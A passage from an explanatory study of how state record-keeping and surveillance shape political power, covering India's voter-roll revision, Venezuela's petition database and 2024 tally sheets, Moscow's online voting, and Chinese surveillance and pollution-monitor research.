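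Researchers could run a better test if some of those officers were stricter than others and cases reached them roughly at random. They could then compare polling booths whose voters' cases went to strict officers with booths whose voters' cases went to lenient ones.

On current evidence, the deletions most likely changed the result in some close seats but not which party governs the state. If so, the revision somewhat enlarged a national incumbent's victory over a state incumbent. But the political scientist Gilles Verniers argues in The Caravan that the revision makes it impossible to draw any definite conclusion from the vote.

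### The commissioners' dissent

In late September 2026 The Indian Express reported that two of the three election commissioners, Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, had formally objected at least 14 times in ten months to decisions about the revision. Together they formed a majority of the commission, which must act unanimously or by majority. They complained of the "gradual centralisation" of the roll database and of orders issued without their knowledge, and called a change to one form "unauthorized and illegal".

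The third member is the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. According to Khan, Modi and the home minister, Amit Shah, appointed Kumar in 2025 over the written dissent of the leader of the opposition, Rahul Gandhi. In Brazil, an independent court ordered the roll audits, and mayors had little influence over them. India's commission is independent too, but the national incumbent had a majority on the panel that chose its head.

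The commission first described "differing views" as a normal part of its deliberations and promised to circulate agendas and minutes. It denied that central software was limiting local officers, but ordered an independent technical audit of its systems. In October it told the Supreme Court that all three members had approved the three orders that launched the revision, according to The Hitavada's *Decisions on SIR roll-out unanimous, EC tells SC* (2026). It added that newspaper reports are not evidence. Even if the launch orders were unanimous, the commissioners' complaint would still hold if the later decisions on software and forms were made without them.

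The day before the commission gave the court this reply, Congress accused it of withholding information about ECINet, according to The New Indian Express' *Cong accuses EC of withholding details on ECINET* (2026).

### Protests and the courts

Thousands protested in Delhi in October 2026 and called for Kumar to resign. Local officers used to handle most disputes over the roll, so voters in Goa and Delhi had little reason to act together. Now both could blame the same commission and software. Tilly described a similar change in Europe, where direct rule gave people in distant provinces a shared opponent. The revision may therefore have helped the BJP in one state while giving its challengers a national cause.

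The Supreme Court has pressed the commission without stopping the revision. On 5 October it said it would annul any decisions that broke the law. It later declined to order the commission to preserve its files, as Hindustan Times' *SC refrains from directing ECI to preserve files* (2026) reports. The judges also issued notices to Gandhi and other opposition leaders over a march to the court and said that nobody could browbeat the judiciary, according to Mohanty's *SC issues notice to ECI on SIR, voter deletions* (2026).

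The Supreme Court intervened most firmly in Delhi, where the draft roll left out 4.7 million of 14.5 million voters. It told the Election Commission to find a way to reach them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Finally Targets EC’s Flawed Roll Revisions* (2026). It also lifted a 30 October deadline for adding names (Moneycontrol Hindi, 2026). The judges asked why people who had been on the 2026 roll had to apply as new voters, and the commission agreed to consider letting those who had moved use other forms (Jain, *Delhi SIR : Why Deleted Voters Asked To File Form 6*, 2026). A week later the petitioners returned to court because the commission was still telling deleted voters to use the form for new ones.

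On 17 November the court postponed the opposition leaders' petitions until 9 December. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that the court issued no formal notice on their newest pleas but allowed the commission to reply. The opposition alliance has asked the court for permission to ask the commission 48 questions about the revision.

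## Voter databases and vote tallies in Venezuela, with online voting in Moscow

In Venezuela, supporters of President Hugo Chávez used the electoral roll to identify his opponents. Twenty years later, the opposition used printouts from the state's voting machines to show that Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, had lost an election. In both cases the incumbent was the national ruler, and the records came from the National Electoral Council, which favoured the government.

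### How a petition became a database

Venezuela's constitution of 1999 lets voters remove an elected official after the midpoint of a term. If a fifth of registered voters sign a petition, the electoral council must hold a recall vote. Chávez's opponents organised three petitions in just over a year:

| Petition | Signatures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | Almost 1.6 million | The Supreme Court blocked the non-binding vote it asked for |
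| February 2003 | 2.8 million | The council rejected it because people had signed before the midpoint of Chávez's term |
| November–December 2003 | Nearly 3.5 million | It led to a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59 per cent |

Officials have to check a petition, so its signers cannot stay anonymous. Chávez pointed this out on national television in October 2003, listing what each signer would leave on record, including an identity card number and a fingerprint. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, posted the signers' names on a website, saying people could check whether the opposition had forged their signatures.

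In the spring of 2004 the third list became part of a computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. A user who entered an identity card number could see that person's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed the third petition, and whether they took part in several government social programmes. Whoever built Maisanta must therefore have had welfare records as well as the electoral roll. After Chávez won the recall vote, copies spread through government offices, and people began to report losing their jobs because of the program.

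### What signing cost

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used the database to measure the damage. The national household survey recorded people's jobs and pay but not their politics, so the researchers linked it to the database by birth date, sex and parish, which both sources contained or implied. A parish has about 25,000 inhabitants on average, and few of them share both a sex and an exact birth date. The researchers could therefore tell, for about two-thirds of the adults in the survey, whether each had signed.

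They then ran a difference-in-differences analysis. Before the petitions, people who later signed at least one earned almost 10 per cent more than people who did not. The gap held steady until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The published version, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), reports the same fall in earnings but a 1.3-point fall in employment.

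People who worked in the same industries as the signers but had not signed suffered no such loss, which is evidence against ordinary economic causes such as a downturn in those industries. The comparison between petitions is better evidence. Maisanta flagged only the third petition, and people who signed it lost about 9 per cent of their earnings, while people who signed only the first or second lost nothing. By one estimate, though, third-petition signers' pay had already fallen by about 3 per cent in 2003–04, before the program circulated widely, so the program may not account for the whole loss.

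Some of the signers moved out of public employment, where the government could act on the list directly. Their chance of having a public-sector job fell by 1.7 percentage points, or roughly a tenth, and more of them ended up in informal work, which usually paid worse. In the researchers' 2008 survey, about a quarter of those who had changed jobs because of a layoff attributed the layoff to their political opinions. That is a small group, because only 13 per cent of the 1,248 respondents had changed jobs since 2002.

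The study measured how much ordinary voters lost by opposing Chávez, not whether the list kept him in office. He had won the recall vote before most offices had the program, when rising oil prices had made him popular again. The list could have helped him later by frightening people, since someone who has watched a colleague lose a ministry job over a signature will probably hesitate before signing anything else. No one has measured how many people were deterred this way.

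### The homeland card

The next petition drive was against Maduro, in 2016, and the electoral council suspended it. At the end of that year Maduro launched the homeland card, an identity card that the Chinese company ZTE had developed. About half of Venezuela's 30 million people held one by early 2018, according to Axios' *Votes for butter* (2018). The card gave access to subsidised food, medicine and fuel, and to housing, cash bonuses and pensions, as the OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* describes. (The OAS is the Organization of American States, a regional body.)

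The card's database had many more fields for each person than Maisanta, which had only a few. Caracas Chronicles' *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018), a furious summary of a Reuters investigation, lists fields for family details, income, property, medical history, benefits received, social media use and party membership. Party membership, unlike income and family details, has no bearing on whether a household needs food.

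At the regional elections of 2017, people had to renew the card at booths called "red points", which the ruling party had set up beside polling stations, according to the Wilson Center's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*. In April 2018 Maduro announced that he meant to reward people who registered their card at a red point after voting in that May's presidential election. The OAS also collected testimonies that officials used the card to check how people had voted. Its selection of testimony calls for some caution because it was in open conflict with Maduro's government, but Maduro made his promise of rewards in public.

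Scanning a card at a booth can show that its holder turned out, but not whom the holder voted for. The government could still gain if most cardholders were its supporters, or if enough of the others doubted that the ballot was secret. The president could also decide whether to pay a bonus and who would receive it, unlike Indian politicians bound by fixed rules.

The best evidence on benefits and voting concerns food parcels, and it suggests that the government did more than feed its loyalists. In November 2021 the opposition's candidate for governor of Barinas, Chávez's home state, appeared to have won, but the Supreme Court disqualified him and the election was repeated in January. Rodriguez (2023), one of the economists who had studied Maisanta, treated the repeat election as a natural experiment and compared voters in Barinas with voters in the state of Apure, which did not have one. The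 new election made people in Barinas more likely to receive food parcels, and the increase was larger for moderate opposition and third-party voters. Officials seem to have sent extra food to people whose votes they might still win, though the opposition won the second election too. The study does not show whether officials used the card to find these voters.

### A voting system that rivals could check

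Maduro's government also inherited voting machines that made it hard to falsify a count without leaving evidence. Kronick (2024) describes them in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*. A voter shows an identity card, scans a thumb and chooses on a touchscreen with photographs of the candidates, much as on Brazil's machines. The machine prints the choice on a slip, which the voter checks and drops into a ballot box.

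When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet, a long receipt with each candidate's total and a QR code that contains the same figures. It transmits its result to the electoral council only after printing the sheet. Each candidate can have a witness in the room, who is entitled to a copy of the sheet. Poll workers, whom the council picks by lot from the voters registered there, must then open about half of the ballot boxes, count the slips by hand and compare the result with the sheet. The council is also supposed to publish every machine's results.

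A fraudster would therefore have to get past two checks. If the council altered a result after receiving it, the published figure would not match the witnesses' copies. If someone had programmed the machines to print false sheets, the sheets would not match the hand counts.

According to Kronick, Chávez adopted such a system, though he wanted to stay in power indefinitely, because he had a majority at the time. He had no need to falsify results but had to defend real ones against accusations of fraud. The first version, in 2004, did this badly because the council arranged hand counts for only 1 per cent of the boxes and turned out not to have chosen them at random. Suspicion about that year's recall vote never went away. The council later raised the share to about half and let poll workers draw the boxes on the spot.

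This helped Maduro in 2013, when he won his first presidential election by about 224,000 votes out of 15 million and his opponent, Henrique Capriles, alleged fraud. The council extended the hand count to every box, and the slips matched the machines. It also compared fingerprints and found 245 definite and 10,726 possible duplicates, far too few to change the outcome. Capriles never accepted the result, but most governments in Latin America and Europe did.

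The opposition could use the same paper trail to detect government cheating. In 2017 the council's published results for governor of Bolívar state did not match the tally sheets kept by opposition witnesses. In 2021 the opposition's sheets showed that it had won Barinas, and the council was moving towards accepting this when the Supreme Court intervened.

### Collecting the sheets in July 2024

Before the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the authorities barred the most popular opposition leader, María Corina Machado, from standing. Edmundo González, a retired diplomat, ran in her place. The opposition expected the electoral council to announce a false result, so it prepared to collect the tally sheets from about 30,000 voting machines before the announcement.

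ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* uses interviews with participants to reconstruct how the opposition collected the sheets. The campaign trained 90,000 party representatives, who learned that the law allowed them to get their copy of the tally sheet before the voting machine sent the results to Caracas, and to stay beside the machine until it had done so. Soldiers, militia members and ruling-party loyalists guarded the polling stations and kept some representatives out. Those who got in stayed, in some places until after 11 p.m.

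They used an app to scan the QR codes, which gave the campaign figures that evening. The paper sheets still had to get to scanners so that others could examine the sheets themselves. Where representatives could not reach a scanner safely, other volunteers met them and carried the sheets onward by motorcycle, car, bicycle and boat. By the time the council's president, Elvis Amoroso, handed Maduro a certificate of victory on television, the opposition had scanned more than half of the sheets. It put them on a website where voters could enter an identity number and see the sheet from their own machine.

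The legal right to a copy of each tally sheet was not enough. Enrique Márquez, another candidate and a former member of the electoral council, said officials had kept most of his witnesses out and refused to give sheets to the rest. The main opposition had also failed to collect and keep enough sheets in earlier elections, because it was divided and badly organised. Far more people were ready to collect them in 2024 than in 2013, though the records themselves were no better.

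### Two incompatible results

On 2 August the council announced its nearly complete result. It gave no figures for individual machines, although it had published them for almost every election since 2004, and Amoroso blamed a massive attack on its computer systems for the delay. Three outside groups analysed the opposition's sheets:

| Source | Share of machines | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|---|
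| Electoral council | 96.9% | 5.33 million (43%) | 6.41 million (52%) |
| Sheets, Kronick's count | 82.8% | 7.30 million (67%) | 3.32 million (30%) |
| Sheets, Associated Press | 79% | 6.89 million (67%) | 3.13 million (31%) |
| Sheets, MOE Colombia | 73.1% | 6.39 million (67%) | 2.89 million (30%) |

The last three rows differ mainly because some scans were too poor to read. All three come from the same sheets, so their agreement shows that the campaign added up the votes correctly but doesn't show that the sheets were genuine.

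Missing sheets cannot explain the gap between the sheets and the official result. The smallest sample omits a quarter of the machines. Adding them could not reduce González's total, yet the council credited him with a million fewer votes than that sample already contains. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the Colombian election observer group MOE Colombia, found that González led by 3.5 million votes in its sample, while the council's turnout figure left only about 2.8 million votes for all the other machines, too few for Maduro to catch up. Kronick calculated that even if every registered voter at the missing machines had turned out and chosen Maduro, González would still have won by 51.5 per cent to 46.5.

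Either the tally sheets or the official result had to be false. In *AP review*, Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024) decoded almost 24,000 sheets but could not establish that they were authentic. Maduro and his campaign manager said the sheets lacked signatures from poll workers and party representatives. After claims on social media that some signatures were repeated, MOE Colombia looked at the signatures on at least 100 sheets and found one case where they looked alike.

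Kronick first asked whether the machines really printed these sheets on election night. Maduro's witnesses had the same right to a copy as González's, so if the opposition had forged its sheets, thousands of government supporters would have had the originals and a strong reason to produce them. Kronick knew of no credible case in which one did. Videos of poll workers reading results aloud that night also matched the published figures.

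The second step is to use the hand counts to check whether the sheets matched what voters had chosen, since someone could in theory have rigged the machines. The campaign had not collected the forms on which poll workers wrote those counts, but at Kronick's request it asked its witnesses for any photographs they had taken. Several dozen sent one, and every legible form agreed with its sheet. The photographs were not a random sample, and they all came from one side. A journalist who has long covered Venezuelan elections also told Kronick that poll workers probably opened closer to 30 per cent of the boxes than the required half.

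The stronger argument again rests on the government's silence. The electoral council received thousands of hand-count forms, and the government published none, though even one with many more votes for Maduro than the matching tally sheet would have badly embarrassed the opposition. Kronick concluded that the opposition's figures almost certainly reflect the votes cast, and it is hard to find another explanation that fits.

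### What the proof changed, and what it did not

The sheets changed how other governments responded to the result. The United States declared within days that González had won the most votes. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, which were on better terms with Maduro, did not go that far, but they asked the council to release detailed figures and declined to endorse its result. In 2013, a similar appeal to the paper trail had helped Maduro win foreign recognition.

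The security forces stayed with Maduro. Thousands protested, and the government said it had arrested hundreds. Masked men ransacked the opposition's headquarters on the day it released its scans. Maduro asked the Supreme Court, which his allies controlled, to audit the election, and in late August it confirmed his victory. González went into exile in Spain in September, and Maduro began a third term in January 2025. The records had shown who won, but no court or electoral authority was independent enough to act on them.

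US forces finally removed Maduro in January 2026, capturing him in a raid and taking him to New York, where he is awaiting trial on drug-trafficking charges. The presidency passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, rather than to González. Her 180-day interim mandate was due to expire in early July (MercoPress, 2026, *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake*). In September Rodríguez, still acting president, promised the United Nations that elections would take place at a moment of the people's choosing (Batschke, 2026, *Venezuela's acting leader, at UN for first address, promises elections*).

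In late October Machado returned to Venezuela after ten months abroad. Four days later Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but again gave no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). Rodríguez cited a deep knowledge of how the state works as the reason to lead the transition. The US government also wants a new electoral council, and its plan would have Rodríguez leave the presidency vacant in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). In November the foreign minister promised a new council as well, according to CiudadCCS's *Venezuela avanza hacia la renovación del CNE y el diálogo político*.

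A new electoral council would matter beyond the vote count because it would also hold the voter roll and voters' fingerprints. The Maisanta program began with lists from the existing council.

### Online votes in Moscow

In Moscow, candidates who thought they had been cheated had far less evidence to work with. In Russia's parliamentary election of 17–19 September 2021, the city's voters could vote on paper or online, and nearly two million voted online. On the paper ballots, opposition candidates led in about half of the city's 15 constituencies. Most were Communists, and most were backed by Smart Voting, a campaign by the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny to unite voters behind the strongest challenger in each seat.

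The city released the online results the day after polling ended, many hours later than expected. Once officials had added them, pro-government candidates won all 15 seats. Mikhail Lobanov, a mathematician standing for the Communists, lost to Yevgeny Popov, a presenter on state television, despite leading him by more than 10,000 paper votes. The result favoured the national ruling party, United Russia, but a local incumbent, Mayor Sergei Sobyanin, ran the system. The city's information technology department had built it, and Sobyanin had endorsed the winning candidates.

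The difference between paper and online votes is suspicious but proves little, because people chose whether to vote on paper or online. The authorities said that government supporters had made more use of the online system, which is possible. The Communists had campaigned against online voting, so their supporters had reason to prefer paper, and Russian journalists reported that public-sector employers had pressed their staff to register online. If so, many of the online votes were cast by real voters who were not entirely free to choose.

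The physicist Maxim Gongalsky and other independent analysts studied the decoded online ballots in the order the system recorded them. Gongalsky concluded that support for the pro-government candidates had shifted over the three days in ways that genuine voting was unlikely to produce. This shift is harder to dismiss than the overall gap. But an employer telling a whole office to vote on Friday morning would also cause a sudden change, so the timing alone cannot distinguish invented votes from votes cast under pressure.

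A recount would have settled the dispute, but none was possible because the online system printed no slip for voters to check and no tally sheet for witnesses to take home. The system also let people vote more than once and counted only their last vote, which officials presented as protection for people whose employers watched them vote. Observers could not check the total because the data available to them did not show which ballot was each voter's last. Officials also blamed repeat voting for the delay in releasing the results. Courts rejected the losing candidates' lawsuits.

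Russia's federal online voting system, which the region surrounding Moscow uses, gives outsiders even less information. According to *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024), it publishes only the totals and the times at which it issued and received each ballot, and outsiders cannot see how the ballots were marked.

The Moscow results are therefore open to serious doubt, but no one can say with confidence who won each seat. Venezuela's challengers faced a more openly hostile government, yet they could show who had won within a day because the voting machines had printed the tallies before any official could change them. Moscow made electronic voting the default for its 2024 city council election, and residents who wanted a paper ballot had to apply in advance.

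## Digital surveillance and facial recognition in China

China's Communist Party allows no competitive national elections, and people who dislike its rule have good reason to keep quiet. Its leaders have no equivalent of Maisanta, the Venezuelan program that listed who had signed against Chávez. Since the late 1990s the police have built other ways to find opponents, starting with identity databases and internet monitoring and later adding street cameras and facial recognition.

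China has 31 provinces, about 335 prefectures (most of them a city and its surrounding counties) and about 3,000 counties and urban districts. Party superiors, not voters, decide whether to promote local leaders, and a protest can hurt a leader's chances. Surveillance can therefore help national and local leaders against citizens, and also help national leaders check local ones.

### Buying off everyone or arresting a few

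Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* starts with a ruler who faces two kinds of opponent. Radicals hate the regime and are ready to organise a protest, while moderates have milder grievances and will join only if someone else leads. A protest can threaten the regime only if both groups take part.

A ruler who cannot tell radicals from anyone else has few good options. Mass arrests provoke a backlash and damage the economy. Paying off individual opponents is expensive, and a radical may take the money and protest anyway. The ruler therefore spends on things that everyone can use, such as clinics and pensions, which keeps moderates from joining protests even though it does not win over the radicals.

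Better information about dissidents can make repression cheaper than spending on public services. Suppose that a county of 500,000 people, about the Chinese average, can keep moderates content by spending an extra 20 yuan a head on clinics, or 10 million yuan a year. Watching or detaining one suspect costs 50,000 yuan. If the police have narrowed their suspects down to 1,000 people, repression costs 50 million yuan and the clinics are cheaper. If they can name the 50 people who would organise a protest, repression costs only 2.5 million. With these invented figures, the ruler switches from clinics to repression once the list has fewer than 200 names.

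Xu therefore expects better surveillance to bring more arrests and less spending on the public, leaving even people who never protest worse off. Other scholars expect nearly the opposite, because a government that knows what people are angry about could spend more on fixing it. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large oil revenues, since a ruler with oil money can afford to buy off many more people.

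### The Golden Shield

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's central government approved in 2001 and mostly paid for. The first phase gave local police a database of residents, linked to similar databases across the country, and a separate blacklist of people to watch. It also put identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities) bought a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted police in the petitioner's home area, who sent officers to stop the journey.

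In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing this phase, while about 280 others finished later. Xu used difference-in-differences to compare county budgets in the two groups from 1994 to 2007. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 per cent more in counties where the system was finished. Controlling for each county's spending in the previous year reduces the estimate to 3.6 per cent, and matching counties on their earlier trends gives 6.9 per cent.

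These figures cover only two years after the system was complete, and a police force that wins an award may have been expanding anyway. Some of the money also went to fighting ordinary crime. Xu therefore also looked at arrests, using the second phase, which brought street cameras to about 650 pilot counties and districts in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, keeps a database of political prisoners with 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017.

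Counties with the new cameras detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties. This nearly doubles the average of 0.13, but amounts to only about one extra known detention per county every ten years. The result holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. By 2017 the gap had closed, perhaps because the police had already jailed most local activists or because the rest had learned to hide. The database depends on human rights groups hearing of a case, so part of the increase could come from better reporting in the pilot counties.

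The budgets also show what happened to spending on the public after the first phase:

| County spending | Change relative to counties without the finished system (million yuan a year) |
|---|---|
| Public security | +28.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 |
| Education | −4.3 (n.s.) |
| Agriculture | −9.9 |

*n.s. = not statistically significant.*

Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. The three shortfalls together exceed the extra security spending by more than half, so county leaders were not simply moving money from welfare to security. Xu argues that they no longer needed to buy as much public goodwill and could spend the savings on construction projects that impress their superiors.

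The evidence that surveillance reduced public services is weaker than the evidence that it increased repression. In the second phase, counties with cameras ended up with 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds and 4.7 per cent less grain than other counties, but there was no clear change in the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Xu treats harvests as a sign of government support for farming, but a county that the ministry chose for street cameras may also have been losing farmland to housing.

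### Unrest and the market for facial recognition

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, measured whether protests became rarer, which Xu had not done, for the later period when police were buying facial recognition. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, which uses software to extract events from news reports worldwide. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

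When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. A few prefectures account for much of the unrest, so one standard deviation is nearly eight times the average, and the estimate mostly describes how police respond to serious unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

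### What the weather reveals

Police buy facial recognition where there has been unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of the technology could make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on police purchases. They used a statistical program to search 18 weather measures, and combinations of them, for the best predictors of unrest in a prefecture, and thunder was among the strongest. The program also accounted for whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, because weather matters little when nobody is planning to protest.

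They then found that weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. When past purchases were one standard deviation higher, the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought many cameras as well as facial recognition, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

The weather is close to random, but the purchases are not, so prefectures that bought more facial recognition may also have controlled protest better in other ways. Beraja and colleagues found no clear effect from AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which is evidence against the idea that places with technically minded local governments simply have less protest. Controlling for police hiring did not change the result. However, the estimate of a quarter is only weakly significant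 in two of the four versions they report.

They also used the weather to test whether unrest causes purchases, and estimated a larger effect, about 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate depends on how the program randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median was 0.24, much closer to the original 0.20.

A more basic problem is that the data on unrest may be unreliable. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, while the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Software can misread news stories, and the Chinese press answers to the Party. Under-reporting that stays constant within each prefecture would have little effect on the results, because the method compares each prefecture with itself over time. But if police who bought facial recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if real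 unrest did not.

Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. Their counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. These checks make it unlikely that missing news reports explain the whole result, but they do not directly test whether coverage got worse where the police bought the technology.

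Security contracts helped the firms that won them. Two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Police contracts can give a firm money and access to large amounts of data, both useful for developing other products. The contractors also became more likely to export, and firms without contracts do not seem to have suffered.

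This gives the industry a commercial interest in political control, while the government gets better tools from the industry. Beraja and colleagues report results on local unrest rather than the survival of the regime, and they do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

### Watching the officials

National leaders also need to know what their own officials are doing, and they often have to rely on those officials to tell them. City governments, for example, reported their own air pollution readings, and low readings gave mayors a better record to show their superiors. The national government suspected tampering and introduced monitors that sent readings automatically.

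Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after the day each city's monitoring became automatic. The switch would not have changed actual pollution, but reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association, readings rose in more than 70 per cent of the cities, so the manipulation was widespread. Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported the most. Residents searched online for face masks and air filters more often once the readings were automatic.

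City officials then found other ways to look good, such as reducing pollution where the government measured it. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses satellite data to show that pollution near the automatic monitors did fall, by 3.2 per cent relative to areas farther away.

Others interfered with the equipment, which local environmental bureaus still ran. In late 2016 the national government handed about 1,500 monitoring stations to six private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that city governments responded by giving more contracts to the firm that ran their stations. After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings on the ground fell while satellite measurements stayed the same.

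Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, reports the paper's rough estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's gains in the affected cities, but doubts that the evidence is conclusive. The satellite data have a resolution of 10 kilometres, so they could miss a real improvement around a station. A city might also hire the firm because it already works there. Even if the officials were cheating, Yang points out, they now had to award a contract to do so, whereas earlier they could tamper with the readings for free.

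Cruder tampering continued under the new system. Yang describes a 2018 case in Linfen, Shanxi province, where environmental officials and staff of one of the six firms blocked air inlets and sprayed water on sensors, cutting readings by 30 to 50 per cent. A former director went to prison for two years.

### Complaints that stayed in the prefecture

Information about corruption, unlike a sensor's dust readings, usually has to pass through people. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) studied leaked emails from the Party's propaganda department in one prefecture in south-central China. The department monitored the internet for complaints that were making people angry. Its 643 reports from 2012 to 2014 covered 3,423 complaints. It sent some reports to the provincial authorities and kept others within the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could see which complaints it considered important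 but did not pass on.

Complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to reach the province than complaints about schools or pollution. The department also tended to keep quiet about wrongdoing in counties under the prefecture if they had ties to the prefecture's leaders through a shared workplace or birthplace, while complaints about other counties were more likely to reach the province.

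The complaints the department passed on were genuine, which probably made its omissions harder to detect and punish. Most of the complaints it withheld were still on public websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, but provincial officials would have had to look for them. Indian officials had similarly shaped what Andhra Pradesh's leaders heard about Smartcards, until researchers surveyed the recipients. The leaked archive covers only one prefecture, and others may behave differently.

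### When people object

Surveillance could also turn people against the government that uses it. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two online survey experiments in spring 2023 with 2,133 respondents in total. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps catch criminals and had helped control Covid-19. Some respondents, chosen at random, also read that the state uses it to monitor everyone's daily activities, some that the state uses it to suppress dissent, and some read both messages.

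The message about repression used real cases from state media. In one, officials used health codes, the phone-based passes that controlled movement during the pandemic, to stop people from withdrawing their money from banks. Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

| Kind of surveillance | Average support | Change after reading both messages |
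|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phone locations | about 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysing phone use | about 2.2 | −0.22 |

People largely accepted cameras but were much less comfortable with the state watching their phones. Learning what the state does with the information also reduced support for phone surveillance the most. The health-code example may have exaggerated this difference because it was about tracking phones, but the message about monitoring alone, which did not include that example, produced a similar pattern. The message about repression generally lowered support more than the message about monitoring did.

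Chen and Zhan describe a "resistance threshold" beyond which the risks of surveillance seem to outweigh its benefits, but their anonymous survey measured disapproval, not willingness to act on it. Their respondents were mostly internet users under 40, who may know more about surveillance than older or rural people. Some may also have hidden their views, although the results hold after adjusting for how often respondents avoided sensitive questions.

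Disapproval may not lead to protest if surveillance also frightens people. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu asked more than 500 students at two Chinese universities to read about digital surveillance, surveillance by human informers, or neither. Reading about informers clearly lowered students' trust in other people and their view of the regime's legitimacy. Reading about digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no clear effect on legitimacy. Reading about either kind of surveillance made students less willing to protest, partly because they expected fewer others to join in.

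These results are less contradictory than they look. Xu compared digital surveillance with being spied on by classmates and neighbours, which most people would find worse. Chen and Zhan compared different kinds of digital surveillance and told people about specific abuses. The experiments suggest that a government can expand digital surveillance with little open opposition if people know little about how officials use it. National leaders therefore have a reason to keep it discreet, and a local official who visibly abuses it can damage support for the whole system.

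### Who gained at each level

County and prefecture leaders have probably gained the most from surveillance of citizens. The national government paid for most of the Golden Shield, while local leaders got a cheaper way to prevent the protests that threaten their careers. They gained less when the national government collected information about them directly, as it did with the air monitors, though many found ways to regain some control.

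Local activists lost the most, because the police could find them before they had organised anything. National leaders presumably benefit when local protests do not spread, but studies that compare counties or prefectures cannot show how much safer surveillance has made national leaders.

The Golden Shield may even have made it harder for national leaders to learn about local abuses. Petitioners often travel to Beijing because local officials have mistreated them or ignored their complaints. The ticket alerts warn the police in the petitioner's home area, who work for the local government the petitioner may be trying to expose. The national system can thus help a county keep its critics away from Beijing.

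## What comparisons across countries show

Studies of Chinese counties could not show whether capable states protect their national rulers. To find out, political scientists compare countries with each other, or each country with its own past. They first have to score how capable each state is, and much of their disagreement comes from how they do this.

### How to score a state

Inferring capacity from its results can make an argument circular, for example when someone measures capacity by low crime and then reports that capable states have less crime. In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020) instead built an index of "information capacity" from five institutions: a regular and reliable census, a civil register (of events such as births and deaths), a population register, a permanent statistical agency and a regular statistical yearbook. The index covers 85 states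 from 1789 onwards.

The index measures a government's ability to collect information, not how it used that information. A missing census lowers the score whether officials were unable to hold one or, as in Lebanon, politicians preferred not to. The sample also consists mainly of states that were sovereign before 1900 (earlier draft by Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2016), so it leaves out most of Africa.

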